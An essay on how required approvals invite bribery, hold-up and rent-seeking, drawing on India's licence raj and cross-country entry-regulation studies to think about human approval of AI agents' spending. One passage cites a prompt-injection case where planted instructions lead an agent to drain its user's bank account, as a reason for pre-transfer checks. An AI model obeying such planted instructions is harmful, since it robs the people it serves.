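# Bribery, hold-up and rent extraction at approval points, and what they imply for human approval of AI actions

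## How a required approval becomes something people pay for

An approval point is a step at which an action cannot go ahead, lawfully or technically, until a designated person consents. Examples include building permits, import licences and a manager's signature on a large invoice. Whoever can give the consent can also sell it, or withhold it until somebody pays. Economists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly in government offices. It now matters for software as well, because companies are building AI systems that can spend money, and many of those systems must wait for a person's approval.

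A regional chain of coffee shops might use an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to buy advertising. (Fortune (2026) reported that Mastercard has announced agents that would do roughly this job.) The agent compares offers, picks a $50,000 campaign from a local advertising firm and prepares the order. Under the chain's rules, the finance manager must agree before any money leaves. She is the approver, who can grant, refuse or delay consent. The applicant is whoever needs that consent, which is formally the AI-run buying operation. But the advertising firm needs it just as much, and it is the one with a reason to pay her.

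The approver can also ignore the request. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for software that governs companies' AI agents, lets the action continue if she says yes and ends it if she says no. If she doesn't answer in time, the action either ends or stays on hold, depending on how the organisation has set up the software. Since the order doesn't go through in either case, an approver who ignores the request has as much power over the advertising firm as one who refuses it, and "I hadn't got to it yet" is easier to defend than a refusal.

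*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a way for agents to pay merchants, with a security check on every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). A merchant can't bribe this user in any meaningful sense, because she is spending her own money and a payment for her approval is a discount. The finance manager can be bribed because the money belongs to the company. *International Cooperation Against Corruption* (Klitgaard, 1998) defines corruption as the misuse of office for unofficial ends. Holding an office means deciding on behalf of others, in private firms as well as in government. *Corruption Around the World* (Tanzi, 1998), a survey from the International Monetary Fund, points to procurement and hiring in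 large private firms.

### Rents, bribes and delays

In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. David Henderson's example, in the encyclopedia on Econlib, is a person who earns $150,000 but would stay in the job for anything over $130,000, and so collects $20,000 in rent. If the advertising firm would have run the campaign for $40,000, the order includes $10,000 of rent. That rent would exist without the approval rule, but the rule put one person in a position to ask for a share of it. In other cases the restriction creates the rent, as when a city licenses only a hundred taxis and each driver can charge more than open competition would allow.

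Rent-seeking means spending resources to obtain a rent without producing anything. Henderson's example is a steel firm that spends a million dollars lobbying for limits on imports. The firm may get more than a million back, so the spending makes sense for the firm, but the lobbying produces no steel, and the economy loses what the lobbyists could otherwise have produced.

A collusive bribe gets the applicant something he has no right to, as when a drunk driver pays a police officer to let him go. An extortionate bribe is payment for something the applicant is already entitled to, as when a driver who stopped at a red light pays the officer not to report that he ran it. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) uses both examples and shows why anyone designing checks should distinguish the two. Rewarding officers for each offence they report makes them harder for drunk drivers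 to bribe, but it also gives a corrupt officer a reason to invent red-light offences.

In their model, extortion is worse than bribery. Extortion penalizes people who followed the rules, which weakens the reason to follow them, whereas a bribe from a guilty driver at least works as a sort of fine. They conclude that an employer should always deter extortion, but may do best to tolerate some collusive bribery where an inspector and the person she inspects can easily forge evidence together. That conclusion would transfer badly to an approver whose mistakes can harm outsiders, for example by allowing a river to be poisoned, because the model includes only an employer, a worker and an inspector.

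Who suggests a bribe first does not determine which kind it is. UNODC's *Bribery versus Extortion* (2018) explains that the UN Convention against Corruption covers both the official who solicits an undue advantage and the person who offers one. An applicant who offers money unprompted may still be a victim if he knows his application won't proceed without it.

Speed money is a bribe to get served sooner, such as a banknote folded into a passport application. Klitgaard counts it among the less damaging kinds of bribe, though whether it shortens or lengthens the queue is disputed.

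Red tape is procedure that burdens applicants without serving the rule's purpose, such as a school asking for the same birth certificate every year. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022), summarising Barry Bozeman, distinguishes "rules born bad" from "good rules gone bad", which have outlived their purpose. People disagree about which procedures count as red tape. The Mercatus Center, which is critical of regulation, acknowledges that the line is often unclear where costs and benefits are hard to count. Guriev's *Red Tape and Corruption* even applies the term to procedure that does some good by revealing information about who should get the permit. A corrupt official can charge applicants to cut the procedure short, but that information is then lost.

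Hold-up means demanding a better deal after the other side has made an investment it cannot recover, as when a caterer doubles the price on the morning of the wedding. If the advertising firm has already paid for billboard space, the finance manager's approval is worth more to it than before it paid. Discretion is an approver's freedom to decide by judgement where no rule fixes the answer, as when a nightclub doorman chooses whom to let in.

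### What makes consent saleable

Four things make an approval worth paying an approver for.

Applicants will pay a bribe only for an approval that is worth something to them. Aidt's survey of the theory, *Economic Analysis of Corruption* (2003), treats rents as a necessary condition for corruption, whether they already exist or the official creates them.

An approver can sell consent only if they can withhold or delay it, so a clerk who must stamp every complete form the same day has very little to sell. Tanzi describes officials who refuse authorisations or delay decisions for months or years.

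The applicant must have nowhere else to go. Tanzi stresses that applicants can often get an authorisation only from one specific office or individual, which gives that official a kind of monopoly. Khalil and colleagues find, in the same spirit, that extortion becomes a more serious threat when the victim has weaker outside opportunities. A second office protects honest applicants better than it protects the public, though: somebody who wants an undeserved yes can use the choice to shop for the most pliable approver. (Several independent offices that must all agree are a different problem, with a theory of their own.)

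Finally, a corrupt decision has to be hard to tell from an honest one. The finance manager may approve the campaign because she likes it, or stall because she is busy. The payment can be ambiguous too, as with concert tickets from the advertising firm. Tanzi says that a bribe implies something in return and a gift should not, but he admits that when a present is large or goes to a relative, it can be unclear whether it is a bribe or a gift.

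Klitgaard summarizes much of this in a formula, C = M + D − A, where corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"* calls it misleading and therefore dangerous. One fault is that, in a sum, enough monopoly would produce corruption even with no discretion. When Klitgaard explains the formula in words, he joins the terms with "and", which is the better reading.

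Aidt gives algebra that does more work. His case is a tax collector who can hide a firm's tax bill, but it fits the finance manager too. Let V be what a corrupt yes is worth to the briber, p the chance that someone uncovers the deal, g the briber's penalty, and k the share of the money that survives the cost of keeping things secret. If the approver can squeeze out everything the briber would pay, she receives

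b = k(V − pg).

On discovery she loses the bribe and her job and pays a penalty f. With w for her pay and w₀ for what she could earn elsewhere, she gains by accepting when

(1 − p)b > p(w − w₀ + f).

Suppose the approval is worth $10,000 to the advertising firm, a fifth of the bribe is spent on keeping it secret, the firm risks a $20,000 penalty, and discovery would cost the manager $40,000 in lost pay and fines. She comes out ahead as long as the chance of discovery stays below about 13%. If the approval were worth $100,000 and nothing else changed, the chance of discovery would have to reach about 64% before she stopped coming out ahead, which would be hard for an auditor to achieve. Controls that work for small approvals can therefore fail badly for large ones, even when the same manager decides both.

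### A fee, a bribe and a wasted day

Suppose three travellers want passports in a hurry and each gives up $100. One pays the official express fee, another bribes the clerk, and the third loses $100 in wages by queuing for a day. The cost to each traveller is the same, but the treasury can use the fee to hire a second clerk, while the clerk keeps the bribe and the lost day of work benefits nobody.

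The bribe is harder to classify, because the clerk gains much of what the traveller loses. Aidt reviews a model in which officials who sell licences to the highest briber pick the same winner, at the same expected price, as an open auction would, and only the recipient of the money differs. He then gives reasons to doubt that real bribery works this way. People spend effort hiding the deal and finding partners for it, and no court will enforce it. The treasury also forgoes money that could have replaced a harmful tax. The objection he considers most basic is that officials may keep a bad rule in force because it brings in bribes. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, likewise argue that illegality and the need for secrecy make bribery much more distorting and costly than taxation. A clerk who takes bribes has a reason to keep the ordinary queue slow. The treasury may have one too,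 if it collects express fees, but those fees are public.

### What the approval is for

These problems matter because approval rules can be useful. Many exist because a deal can suit both parties and harm somebody else. A factory and its customers may be content while its waste pollutes the water that people downstream drink, and the permit office is supposed to take those people into account. Other rules exist to catch errors. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes an attacker who plants instructions where an agent will read them and so gets it to drain its user's bank account; a check before the transfer could stop that. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* suggests human approval for acts such as permanently blocking a bank account or restarting a safety-critical industrial process, where a mistake is harmful or hard to reverse. Approval also leaves a record of who agreed to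 what, which helps to assign responsibility when an action harms another party (*Infrastructure for AI Agents*).

Removing the approvals might not cure the corruption, which seems to depend more on how a state works than on how much it taxes and spends. Tanzi points out that Canada, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden are among the least corrupt countries and have some of the largest public sectors. He is answering a remark by the economist Gary Becker that abolishing the state would abolish corruption.

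Some rules are worth evading. Aidt retells a comparison from the early 1960s, when Chile and Brazil both controlled food prices during high inflation. Chile's officials enforced the freeze and food production stagnated. Brazil's corrupt officials sabotaged it and production rose. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, and dropping the freeze would have been better than bribing around it. Still, the case shows that the loss from a bribe depends on what the rule was protecting. Bribing past a drink-driving test, for example, puts a drunk driver back on the road.

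### The choices in an approval rule

These questions now apply to AI because human approval has become a common safeguard. The consultancy BCG reports that a clear majority of companies using agents in procurement keep a person in control. Such approvals may become less common, as Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that requiring approval for every purchase will not last and should not. If that is right, the remaining approvals will probably be for large or irreversible actions, where approval is worth most.

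Asking for fewer approvals has a case apart from bribery. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that users who face too many prompts click "approve" by reflex, while too few prompts let irreversible damage through. Its remedy is to block dangerous actions outright, wave low-risk ones through and send only the remainder to a person. That settles where the approval points go. It leaves open who sits at them and what they can charge. Someone drafting an approval rule, for a ministry or for a fleet of AI agents, has to decide roughly the following:

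1. Which actions need approval, and how many approvals does that add up to?
2. What is each approval worth, and what will applicants spend to get it?
3. How many approvers are there, and do they coordinate?
4. Does approval come before or after the applicant has sunk money into the project?
5. How fast must the approver decide, and what follows if she does not?
6. If approvals are limited in number, does an auction or an official choose who gets them?
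7. How can anyone test whether the approvals still keep out the unqualified?
8. Which judgements can software take over?
9. What protects the remaining staff from bribes?
10. For AI-initiated actions, meaning those an AI system proposes or starts itself, who signs today, and how likely is it that somebody will pay for the signature?

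## Deciding what needs approval: India's licence raj

For about forty years, a company in India needed the central government's permission to open a factory, enlarge it, move it or make a new kind of product in it, unless the project was small. Critics called this the licence raj ("raj" means rule), after the British Raj, which ended in 1947. It is a well-documented case of an approval rule that covered too much. Economists can study its effects better than those of most such rules because the government dropped the requirement for some industries years before others.

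### Who had to ask, and for what

*The Industries (Development and Regulation) Act, 1951* applies to factories in a long schedule of industries if they have at least fifty workers, or a hundred if they use no power. An owner needs a licence to open a new factory, move an existing one, undertake a "substantial expansion" or make a "new article". The economist R. K. Hazari, who reviewed the system for the government's Planning Commission, reported in the interim version of *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy* (1966) that officials counted any expansion above 10% of licensed capacity as substantial. A new article could be a product from a different heading of the schedule or one with a trade mark that the factory had not been using when it got its licence, so on paper a soap maker needed permission to launch a second brand.

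Imports came under separate controls, but the two systems overlapped because the *Registration and Licensing of Industrial Undertakings Rules, 1952* gave licence holders preference for import licences and for materials the government rationed.

The same rules set out what an applicant went through. He had to apply before raising money from the public, starting to build or ordering machines. A committee of officials from several ministries then reported on the project. It had to consider the government's plan for the industry or, if there was no plan, existing capacity, demand and supplies, and to comment on the location, the finances, rail transport, skilled staff and any foreign partner. One member of parliament gave an even longer list in a debate of March 1969, including power supply and the return on capital. The ministry had three months to decide, but the clock started again whenever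 it asked for more information. (Since 2019 it has had five months.)

From 1964, successful applicants first got a letter of intent, and received the licence only after completing various preliminaries. If they needed foreign machinery, as most did, another body, the Capital Goods Committee, had to release the foreign currency. Hazari counted 251 licensed projects that, as of 1 January 1964, had been waiting more than a year for this clearance.

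Hazari lists the aims, which were reasonable: steering investment towards the national plan's priorities, preventing monopoly, protecting small producers, encouraging new entrepreneurs, spreading industry across the regions and modernising technology. The government also wanted India to make what it had been importing. Foreign currency was the most pressing concern, because imports made up roughly two-thirds of what applicants proposed to spend on equipment. If everyone had been free to build, many factories might have stood half-finished while their owners waited for machines.

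Big business had not been against planning either. In the Bombay Plan of 1944, J. R. D. Tata, G. D. Birla and other industrialists called for state investment in heavy industry and for import controls. Even Hazari, a severe critic of licensing, thought that the market alone could not have industrialised India in the early 1950s, and he gave licensing some credit for creating an "urge to industrialise". In November 1956, the government told parliament that licensing was working very smoothly and that it had issued about 1,450 licences for new factories.

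### How a licence came to be worth so much

Planners set a capacity target for each industry. Once licensed capacity reached the target, officials could turn newcomers away, whether or not that capacity had been built. From 1962 the ministry kept a list of industries in which it rejected applications on these grounds without sending them to the committee. It could change the list every six months.

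Suppose the planners want 100,000 bicycles a year and issue four licences, each for a factory making 25,000. A firm can obtain three of the licences, use one and leave the other two unused, paying only for the paperwork on those two. Buyers then get 50,000 bicycles and the price rises, but the planners refuse a newcomer who offers to make the rest, because they have already licensed all 100,000.

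Hazari thought something like this was happening. Between 1957 and June 1966 the Birla group, then India's second-largest business house, made 938 applications (he counts some more than once) and received 375 approvals. They covered almost every industrial product that India could make, apart from basic steel and power generation. Some applicants had hardly any assets. Manjushree Industries had little beyond its share capital of 5,000 rupees, yet it held licences or letters of intent for acrylic fibre, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning.

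Even a failed application had some value. Hazari says rejected and deferred applications stayed on the waiting list, ahead of new ones from other firms. He inferred that the Birlas tended to "pre-empt" the capacity available for licensing, and repeated this in his final report of September 1967.

Hazari's inference goes further than his evidence on unused licences supports. His licensing records didn't match the files of the Capital Goods Committee. Of the 375 approvals, 209 were for projects that needed imported equipment but never appeared in the Committee's records, while 119 Birla projects that the Committee had approved were missing from his. The gaps therefore don't establish that the Birlas abandoned half their licences. Hazari himself called it an open question how far the group had blocked competitors. Figures in the final report also count against simple favouritism. The 28 largest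 applicants among Indian business houses made 21% of all applications and received 21% of all approvals. They got 38% of the approved investment because their projects were bigger.

The Dutt Committee, an official inquiry, went further in its 1969 report. According to the 1991 Project's *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee (1969)*, a summary from the Mercatus Center, the committee found that officials had given several licences in one industry to the same business house, often with excess capacity and in collusion with the house. It also found that some firms had used permits for imported machinery to expand beyond their licensed limits, then asked for approval afterwards. That August a minister told parliament that the government had taken note of the alleged "lapses and improprieties".

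Business disputed this account in a booklet from the Forum of Free Enterprise (1969), which used the committee's own tables to argue that its conclusions did not follow from its facts. The 73 large houses and their second tiers held 23.8% of licences, and 9.3% of theirs had gone unused, against 6% for large independent companies. Those figures make wholesale hoarding unlikely, but they don't rule out harm from the system, because a licence that its owner uses can keep a rival out just as well if officials then declare the industry full.

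Most of this required no bribe. A business house with a good licensing department could collect the rent by submitting many applications early, which was rent-seeking but legal. Bribery also existed, and a government committee under K. Santhanam had reported on it in 1964, but an honest civil service would not have solved the problem that Hazari described.

The government responded by adding another approval. The Dutt Committee recommended keeping licensing with changes, and the Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1969 required large business houses to get further permission before they expanded. This may have restrained some of them, but it also gave officials another decision they could take bribes for.

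### Taking it apart

In 1985, Rajiv Gandhi's government freed about a third of industries from licensing. In 1991, during a balance-of-payments crisis, P. V. Narasimha Rao's government abolished licensing for nearly all the rest. The exceptions covered security, safety, hazardous products and "articles of elitist consumption".

Few people had expected either reform, which helps researchers because firms had little chance to adjust in advance and industries had little chance to lobby for early release. In *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization*, Aghion, Burgess and colleagues (2008) used records of registered factories from 1980 to 1997, covering 16 states and an average of 64 industries in each. They studied industries before and after the government stopped requiring licences, and compared them with industries that still needed licences. The number of factories rose by about 6% after the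 change. Output rose by about 3%, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

The average hid large differences between states, with output rising in nine and falling in seven. To explain them, Aghion and colleagues scored each state's changes to the law on industrial disputes, adding a point for a change that favoured workers and subtracting one for a change that favoured employers. They then estimated

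y(i,s,t) = α(i,s) + η(i,t) + β(s,t) + θ · d(i,t) · r(s,t) + ε(i,s,t),

where y is the logarithm of output of industry i in state s in year t, d is 1 once the industry no longer needs licences, r is the state's labour score and ε is the unexplained remainder. The α, η and β terms absorb whatever is permanent about an industry in a state, whatever happens to that industry nationwide in a given year, and whatever happens to that state in that year. The estimate of θ was −0.054, so each extra point in workers' favour lowered the response of output to delicensing by about 5%. By 1997 output in Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu, with the laws most favourable to employers, was around 10% higher than if labour law had made no difference to the reform. In West Bengal it was 18% lower.

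The result held when they accounted for tariffs and foreign investment, which the government was also liberalising. They think that firms expanded or set up where labour law suited them and undercut producers elsewhere. Abolishing an approval may therefore benefit places where the remaining rules are easy to live with and harm other places.

*Identifying the Aggregate Productivity Effects of Entry and Size Restrictions* (Chari 2009, a draft of an article published in 2011) examines how much productivity rose when the government lifted limits on entry and size. Chari compared 41 industries where the government lifted the limits in 1985 with 170 where it did not, using factory surveys from before and after the change. In the 41 industries, existing factories grew first and some closed. New factories opened in large numbers only after 1988.

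Chari used this delay to separate the two limits. His model treats the licence to enter as a fixed cost f, and the licence to produce as a charge t that weighs more heavily on large factories. (In practice officials enforced output limits by controlling how much coal and other material a factory received.) If x is the production cost of the least efficient firm that can survive, then

average factory size = x / [t(k + 1)], and x is proportional to (t · f)^(1/(k+2)),

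where k describes how widely firms' costs vary. The growth of factories before newcomers arrived implied that t had fallen by about 22%. By 1991 that growth had disappeared again, as new and smaller factories opened. If average size ends up where it began, the first equation says that x must have fallen in the same proportion as t. Chari puts the gain in productivity at 21.5%. With k at about 2.2, the second equation attributes roughly a quarter of it to the easier size limits and three-quarters to easier entry. (The draft's abstract has these shares the wrong way round, but the introduction and the calculation agree.)

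That is a large gain for a change in paperwork, but the estimate depends heavily on the model, which assumes that no firm is big enough to influence prices. This is a strange assumption for an economy of protected business houses. On the other hand, the government had also relaxed some limits for the comparison industries, so the figure may leave out part of the reform's benefit.

Neither study measures bribery. Chari's f includes bribes, but it also includes months of waiting and the cost of preparing applications, and he infers its fall from factory sizes without observing any payment. Honest but slow officials could have produced the same number. Krueger's estimate that rents came to about 7% of national income doesn't help here, because it concerns import licences. The two studies support the conclusion that the restrictions kept out firms and held back efficient ones, but how much money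 reached officials remains unknown.

Alfaro and Chari (2014), in *Deregulation, Misallocation, and Size* (this is Anusha Chari, a different economist), found that many small firms entered after delicensing, but the dominance of large incumbents went unchallenged. Firms that had grown while the quota protected them kept the factories and market share they had gained.

### What licensing did not explain

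Licensing was not the only reason for India's slow growth, which averaged about 3.5% a year in this period. Tariffs averaged 119% in 1980, according to Aghion and colleagues. The state reserved hundreds of products for small workshops, and power supply and transport were poor. Harrison and her co-authors studied Indian manufacturing from 1985 to 2004 and attribute the rise in average productivity to the opening of trade and foreign investment.

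Some of the shortages also had little to do with too few licences. Mehta (1969), in a booklet against the system, complained that the government had issued too many, 4,794 under the second five-year plan against 998 under the first. Some factories then ran at 40% of capacity because they couldn't get foreign currency or raw materials. These firms were short of import approvals, and issuing more factory licences would only have lengthened the queue for them.

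Corruption also extended beyond factory licences. *Entrepreneurship and Rent Seeking in India* (Rajan, 1988) reports Robert Wade's finding that irrigation engineers in one state paid up to 1.5 million rupees for a two-year posting in the best districts, about 40 times the average yearly salary at that rank. The 1991 reform did not address canals, and it left governments to decide who could convert farmland, mine coal or use the radio spectrum, rights that became far more valuable as the economy grew. The Supreme Court cancelled telecom licences in the 2G case in 2012, and in 2014 it cancelled 214 coal-mining allocations after finding the process arbitrary.

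India is still removing approvals. In its February 2025 budget, the government announced a committee to review licences, permissions and other regulations outside finance. New labour codes took effect that November, replacing the disputes law that Aghion and colleagues scored. Under the codes, a factory needs official permission to lay people off or close only if it has at least 300 workers, up from 100. The 1951 Act remains in force, but only a handful of industries still need a licence under it.

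### Drafting the scope

No study separates the effects of the Indian rule's features on rents, because the government usually removed those features from an industry together. The records suggest that the quota mattered most. A licence lets its holder do business, but under a cap it also keeps competitors out, and firms will pay much more for that. Counting unbuilt capacity towards the quota made things worse, because a firm could use up the quota without building anything. The Act said the government "may" revoke a licence if the holder had not taken "effective steps", such as ordering most of the machinery, but did not require it to. A drafter who needs a cap should count only what exists and let unused approvals lapse automatically.

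Licensing covered too many projects, which would have been easy to fix. According to Hazari, projects above 10 million rupees made up about 14% of applications and 69% of proposed investment in 1964–66. If officials had reviewed only those, they would have covered most of the proposed investment with about a seventh of the work. The existing exemptions were oddly chosen. By 1964 a new factory costing under 2.5 million rupees needed no licence, but a large existing firm needed one for a new product even if it required no investment. Such firms were often the most likely competitors, and officials could reject their applications because others already held enough licences.

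In March 1966, the Swaminathan Committee proposed a better test, under which industries that needed no imported equipment or materials would be exempt from licensing. This tied approval to what was actually scarce. The government exempted 40 industries that year, partly on those grounds.

Vague criteria help an official claim a share of a rent, though they don't create the rent by themselves. A committee that must weigh regional balance, efficiency, small producers and foreign currency, with no ranking among them, can defend almost any answer. It can justify a large plant near Bombay on efficiency, or a small one in Bihar on regional balance. Someone reading the file then can't tell an honest refusal from a corrupt one. On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology advised online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-testing" or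 "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and critics accused it of reviving the licence raj. Two weeks later the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels warning that the output might be unreliable.

The industries that still need a licence include explosives, hazardous chemicals and defence equipment. Applicants may bribe officials for these licences too, and a bad decision could kill people. But safety is no reason to limit how many careful firms make explosives, so a licence need not have any value as a way to keep competitors out.

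## Counting approvals: what comparisons between countries show

India's government freed some industries from licensing years before others, which let economists compare factories with and without a licence rule. Few governments reform in a way that allows this comparison. To learn whether approvals and corruption go together more generally, researchers have mostly compared countries, which requires a measure that means the same thing in Canada as in Mozambique.

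In *The Regulation of Entry*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002) developed the measure that later studies built on. They examined what the law required to open an ordinary company in each of 85 countries in 1999.

### Opening the same firm in 85 countries

A brewery needs more permits than a bookshop, so the researchers applied each country's rules to the same hypothetical firm. It is a domestically owned limited company in the country's largest city. It rents its premises, doesn't trade abroad and, one month after opening, has between 5 and 50 employees. It is exempt from industry-specific rules, including environmental ones.

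A step counts as a procedure if the founder must deal with someone outside the firm, such as a ministry, a notary or a maker of company seals. The shareholders' first meeting doesn't count, because no outsider attends. In Bulgaria the founder collected a certificate from the registry and paid for it at a designated bank, which counted as two procedures.

The researchers measured time by adding up official processing times, assuming that the founder knew every step in advance and did several at once where possible. They counted each visit to an office as at least a day. Two ministries in Cairo, for example, opened only from 11 a.m. to 2 p.m. The cost figures include fees, forms, stamps and notaries, but not bribes. A law firm in each country reported on the rules, and the researchers settled disagreements with officials.

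| Country | Procedures | Business days | Official cost, % of yearly income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Zimbabwe | 5 | 47 | 12.9 |
| Germany | 10 | 42 | 15.7 |
| India | 10 | 77 | 57.8 |
| France | 15 | 53 | 14.3 |
| Mozambique | 19 | 149 | 111.5 |
| Dominican Republic | 21 | 80 | 463.1 |
| Average of all 85 | 10.5 | 47 | 47.1 |

Low fees are not evidence that an office is honest. Djankov and colleagues point out that a corrupt official who must pass the fee on to the treasury may prefer a low fee, since it leaves the applicant with more money for a bribe.

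The count also includes procedures that are not approval points. The French founder had to inform the post office of his new company, and the post office had little power to refuse. That step counts as much as a licence that an official can withhold for a year. The method would also have missed most of the licence raj, because India's 1951 Act generally applied to factories with at least fifty workers and the standard firm has at most fifty. Including the industrial licence would have added only a procedure or two to India's total.

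### Protection or tollbooths

Economists have two broad explanations for these procedures. The first, in the tradition of Arthur Pigou, is that governments regulate because markets fail, and that screening new firms keeps out polluters and sellers of shoddy goods. If that is right, countries with more procedures should have better products and fewer poisonings.

The rival explanation is that somebody profits from the procedures. It may be established firms that want to keep competitors out, as George Stigler argued. Or it may be politicians and officials, who can charge everyone who has to pass, like a town that puts a tollbooth on the main road and blocks the side roads. This tollbooth theory predicts more corruption where there are more procedures, and no benefit to the public. (Andrei Shleifer, one of the paper's authors, had helped to develop it.)

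Djankov and colleagues had corruption scores for 78 of the countries, on a ten-point scale where a higher score means less corruption. Their estimate was

score = 1.13 − 1.87 · ln(procedures) + 1.00 · ln(income per head),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Of two countries with the same income, one with half as many procedures would score about 1.3 points better. That is a strong relationship for such crude data.

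The researchers found no sign that more procedures protected the public. At a given income, countries with more procedures had no less water pollution and no fewer deaths from accidental poisoning. They also had more deaths from intestinal infections and fewer ISO 9000 certificates, which the researchers used to measure product quality.

I would give these last results little weight as a test of whether approvals protect people. ISO 9000 certifies how a firm manages quality, not whether its products are good. The researchers had also exempted their standard firm from environmental rules specific to its industry. On average, only 0.14 of the 10.5 procedures concerned the environment and 0.34 concerned health and safety. About six were general screening, such as proving a clean criminal record, which nobody would expect to reduce pollution. The evidence against protection therefore applies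 to general registration paperwork, and we can infer little from it about approvals for chemical plants or medicines.

At a given income, more democratic and constrained governments had fewer procedures, on five of six measures. The researchers made this comparison to test another defence of regulation, that corruption is an unfortunate side effect of checks a country needs. Governments that answer to the public should have more procedures if procedures protect the public, and fewer if procedures mainly enrich officials.

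This is better evidence for the tollbooth theory, but legal tradition predicted the number of procedures more closely than democracy did. Income and the origin of a country's commercial law (English, French, German, Scandinavian or socialist) together accounted for 63% of the variation in procedures, while income and any one of the political measures accounted for at most 34%. France, for example, was a democracy but had 15 procedures. Some of the variation probably comes from inherited requirements for notaries and stamped ledgers that nobody designed as a tollbooth, and the researchers accept that the pattern in legal origins fits either theory.

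### Does the paperwork cause the corruption?

Countries with many procedures differ from countries with few in a hundred other ways. Suppose an honest civil service improves the corruption score and also keeps paperwork short. If β is the true effect of procedures on the score, γ the effect of honesty, and δ the amount by which honesty changes as procedures increase, a study that leaves honesty out will estimate

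β + γδ.

Since δ is negative here, procedures will look more harmful than they are. This error can be large. The coefficient on procedures was −3.18 without income in the equation and −1.87 with it, so controlling for income removed about two-fifths of the apparent effect. Income is only one of the factors that could matter, and it is easy to measure. For the results on pollution, health and quality, Djankov and colleagues also controlled for press freedom and the quality of the courts. They still found no benefit from procedures, but say they cannot dismiss the concern about unmeasured differences.

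Comparing industries within countries avoids part of this problem. *Red Tape and Delayed Entry* examines whether entry regulation holds back new firms in industries that are expanding because of worldwide changes in demand and technology. It finds that entry into these industries falls short where entry regulation is heavier, even after allowing for property rights, labour rules and economic development. A country's general level of honesty can't easily explain a shortfall in the expanding industries, because it affects all industries. The finding strengthens the case that procedures delay firms, but it isn't evidence about bribes.

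Corruption could also lead to more procedures, rather than the reverse. Under the tollbooth theory it does, because corrupt officials create procedures in order to charge for them. If a reformer abolishes a procedure but leaves those officials in place, they may invent another. Voters who have suffered from dishonest businesses might also demand more checks, which would produce the same correlation even if no official had created a procedure to collect bribes.

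The corruption scores are also limited, because they measure impressions. Djankov and colleagues used Transparency International's 1999 index, which averages surveys and expert ratings. It covers embezzlement and kickbacks in public procurement as well as bribes, so it can't show that anyone paid a bribe to register a company. A manager who has spent four months in queues may well call a country corrupt without having paid anybody. The researchers made sure that their results did not depend on including "red tape" in the measure, but red tape could still have influenced the answers to other questions about corruption.

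The researchers used official waiting times. If they had measured how long founders really waited, deliberate stalling by corrupt officials would have lengthened the waits and made the correlation partly automatic. The drawback of using official times is that they may not match what any founder experienced.

### Rules on paper and deals in practice

In Georgia, the official process for starting a business took 13 procedures, 69 business days and $375, but a founder could hire an advisory firm that finished everything in three days for $610. Djankov and colleagues used the official figures because they were studying the rules, and they don't say whether any of the $610 reached an official.

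Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett (2010), in *Deals versus Rules*, went to the firms. They used the Enterprise Surveys, in which World Bank interviewers ask owners and managers about their own experience, and compared the answers in Africa with Doing Business, the World Bank index that grew out of the 2002 method. The official measures were virtually uncorrelated with what firms reported, and the gap was larger where the formal burden was heavier. They conclude that many African firms face deals, which depend on connections and payments, where the law describes a rule. A heavy procedure gives officials more to bargain over, and firms that escape the official cost still pay to avoid it. (Whether bribes really buy speed is a separate matter, which other studies of firm surveys have tested.)

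Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues report that waits for licences differed more between firms in one country than average waits differed between countries. For example, if the law allows thirty days for a restaurant's operating licence, an owner who knows the mayor might wait three days while another owner waits ninety. The legal limit would not describe either owner's wait, and cutting it to twenty days might not change either one.

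That last comparison is less striking than it sounds, because individuals nearly always vary more than averages do. People's heights differ far more within Sweden than average heights differ between Sweden and Spain. Some firms also wait longer for legitimate reasons, such as a complicated building or an incomplete form. The lack of correlation is more informative, although it may be partly because real firms differ from the standard one.

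*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) extended the comparison to developing countries beyond Africa. The index relied mainly on lawyers, judges and notaries, according to LIRNEasia's 2015 summary of the paper. They know the law well, but a business owner who settles matters informally with an official may never consult them.

Kar, Pritchett and colleagues argue in *Doing business in a deals world* that the index also relied on a second false assumption, that officials really check applicants before clearing them. If they don't, a long list of procedures may bring neither the official delay nor any protection. Lant Pritchett is an author of all three papers, so they don't independently confirm one another, but their argument may explain an odd result in the 2002 data. In the richer half of countries, the coefficient on procedures was −1.87.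 In the poorer half, it was only −0.78, and official waiting time had no detectable relationship with corruption. We would expect this pattern if the official figures describe poorer countries badly.

### The end of Doing Business and what replaced it

Doing Business ranked countries every year, and governments cared about their rank. The World Bank paused the index after an internal report in June 2020 of irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and ended it on 16 September 2021. Investigators from the law firm WilmerHale had found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) describes how insiders, under pressure from national governments, pushed the researchers into changing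 their findings.

A good ranking had become valuable, and the few people who could grant it came under the same sort of pressure as an official who grants licences. The affair has no bearing on the 2002 paper, which used data from 1999, but studies that rely on the affected editions need checking.

The replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), addresses some of the earlier criticism by surveying firms as well as experts. The latest edition, the World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025), covers 101 economies and draws on about 5,000 experts and 58,000 firms. It gives credit for good rules and no longer treats every rule as a burden. Economies average 66 out of 100 for their rules, 54 for the public services that help firms comply, and 60 for how easily firms comply in practice. For construction permits and property, the last score includes the actual time and cost of completing the process.

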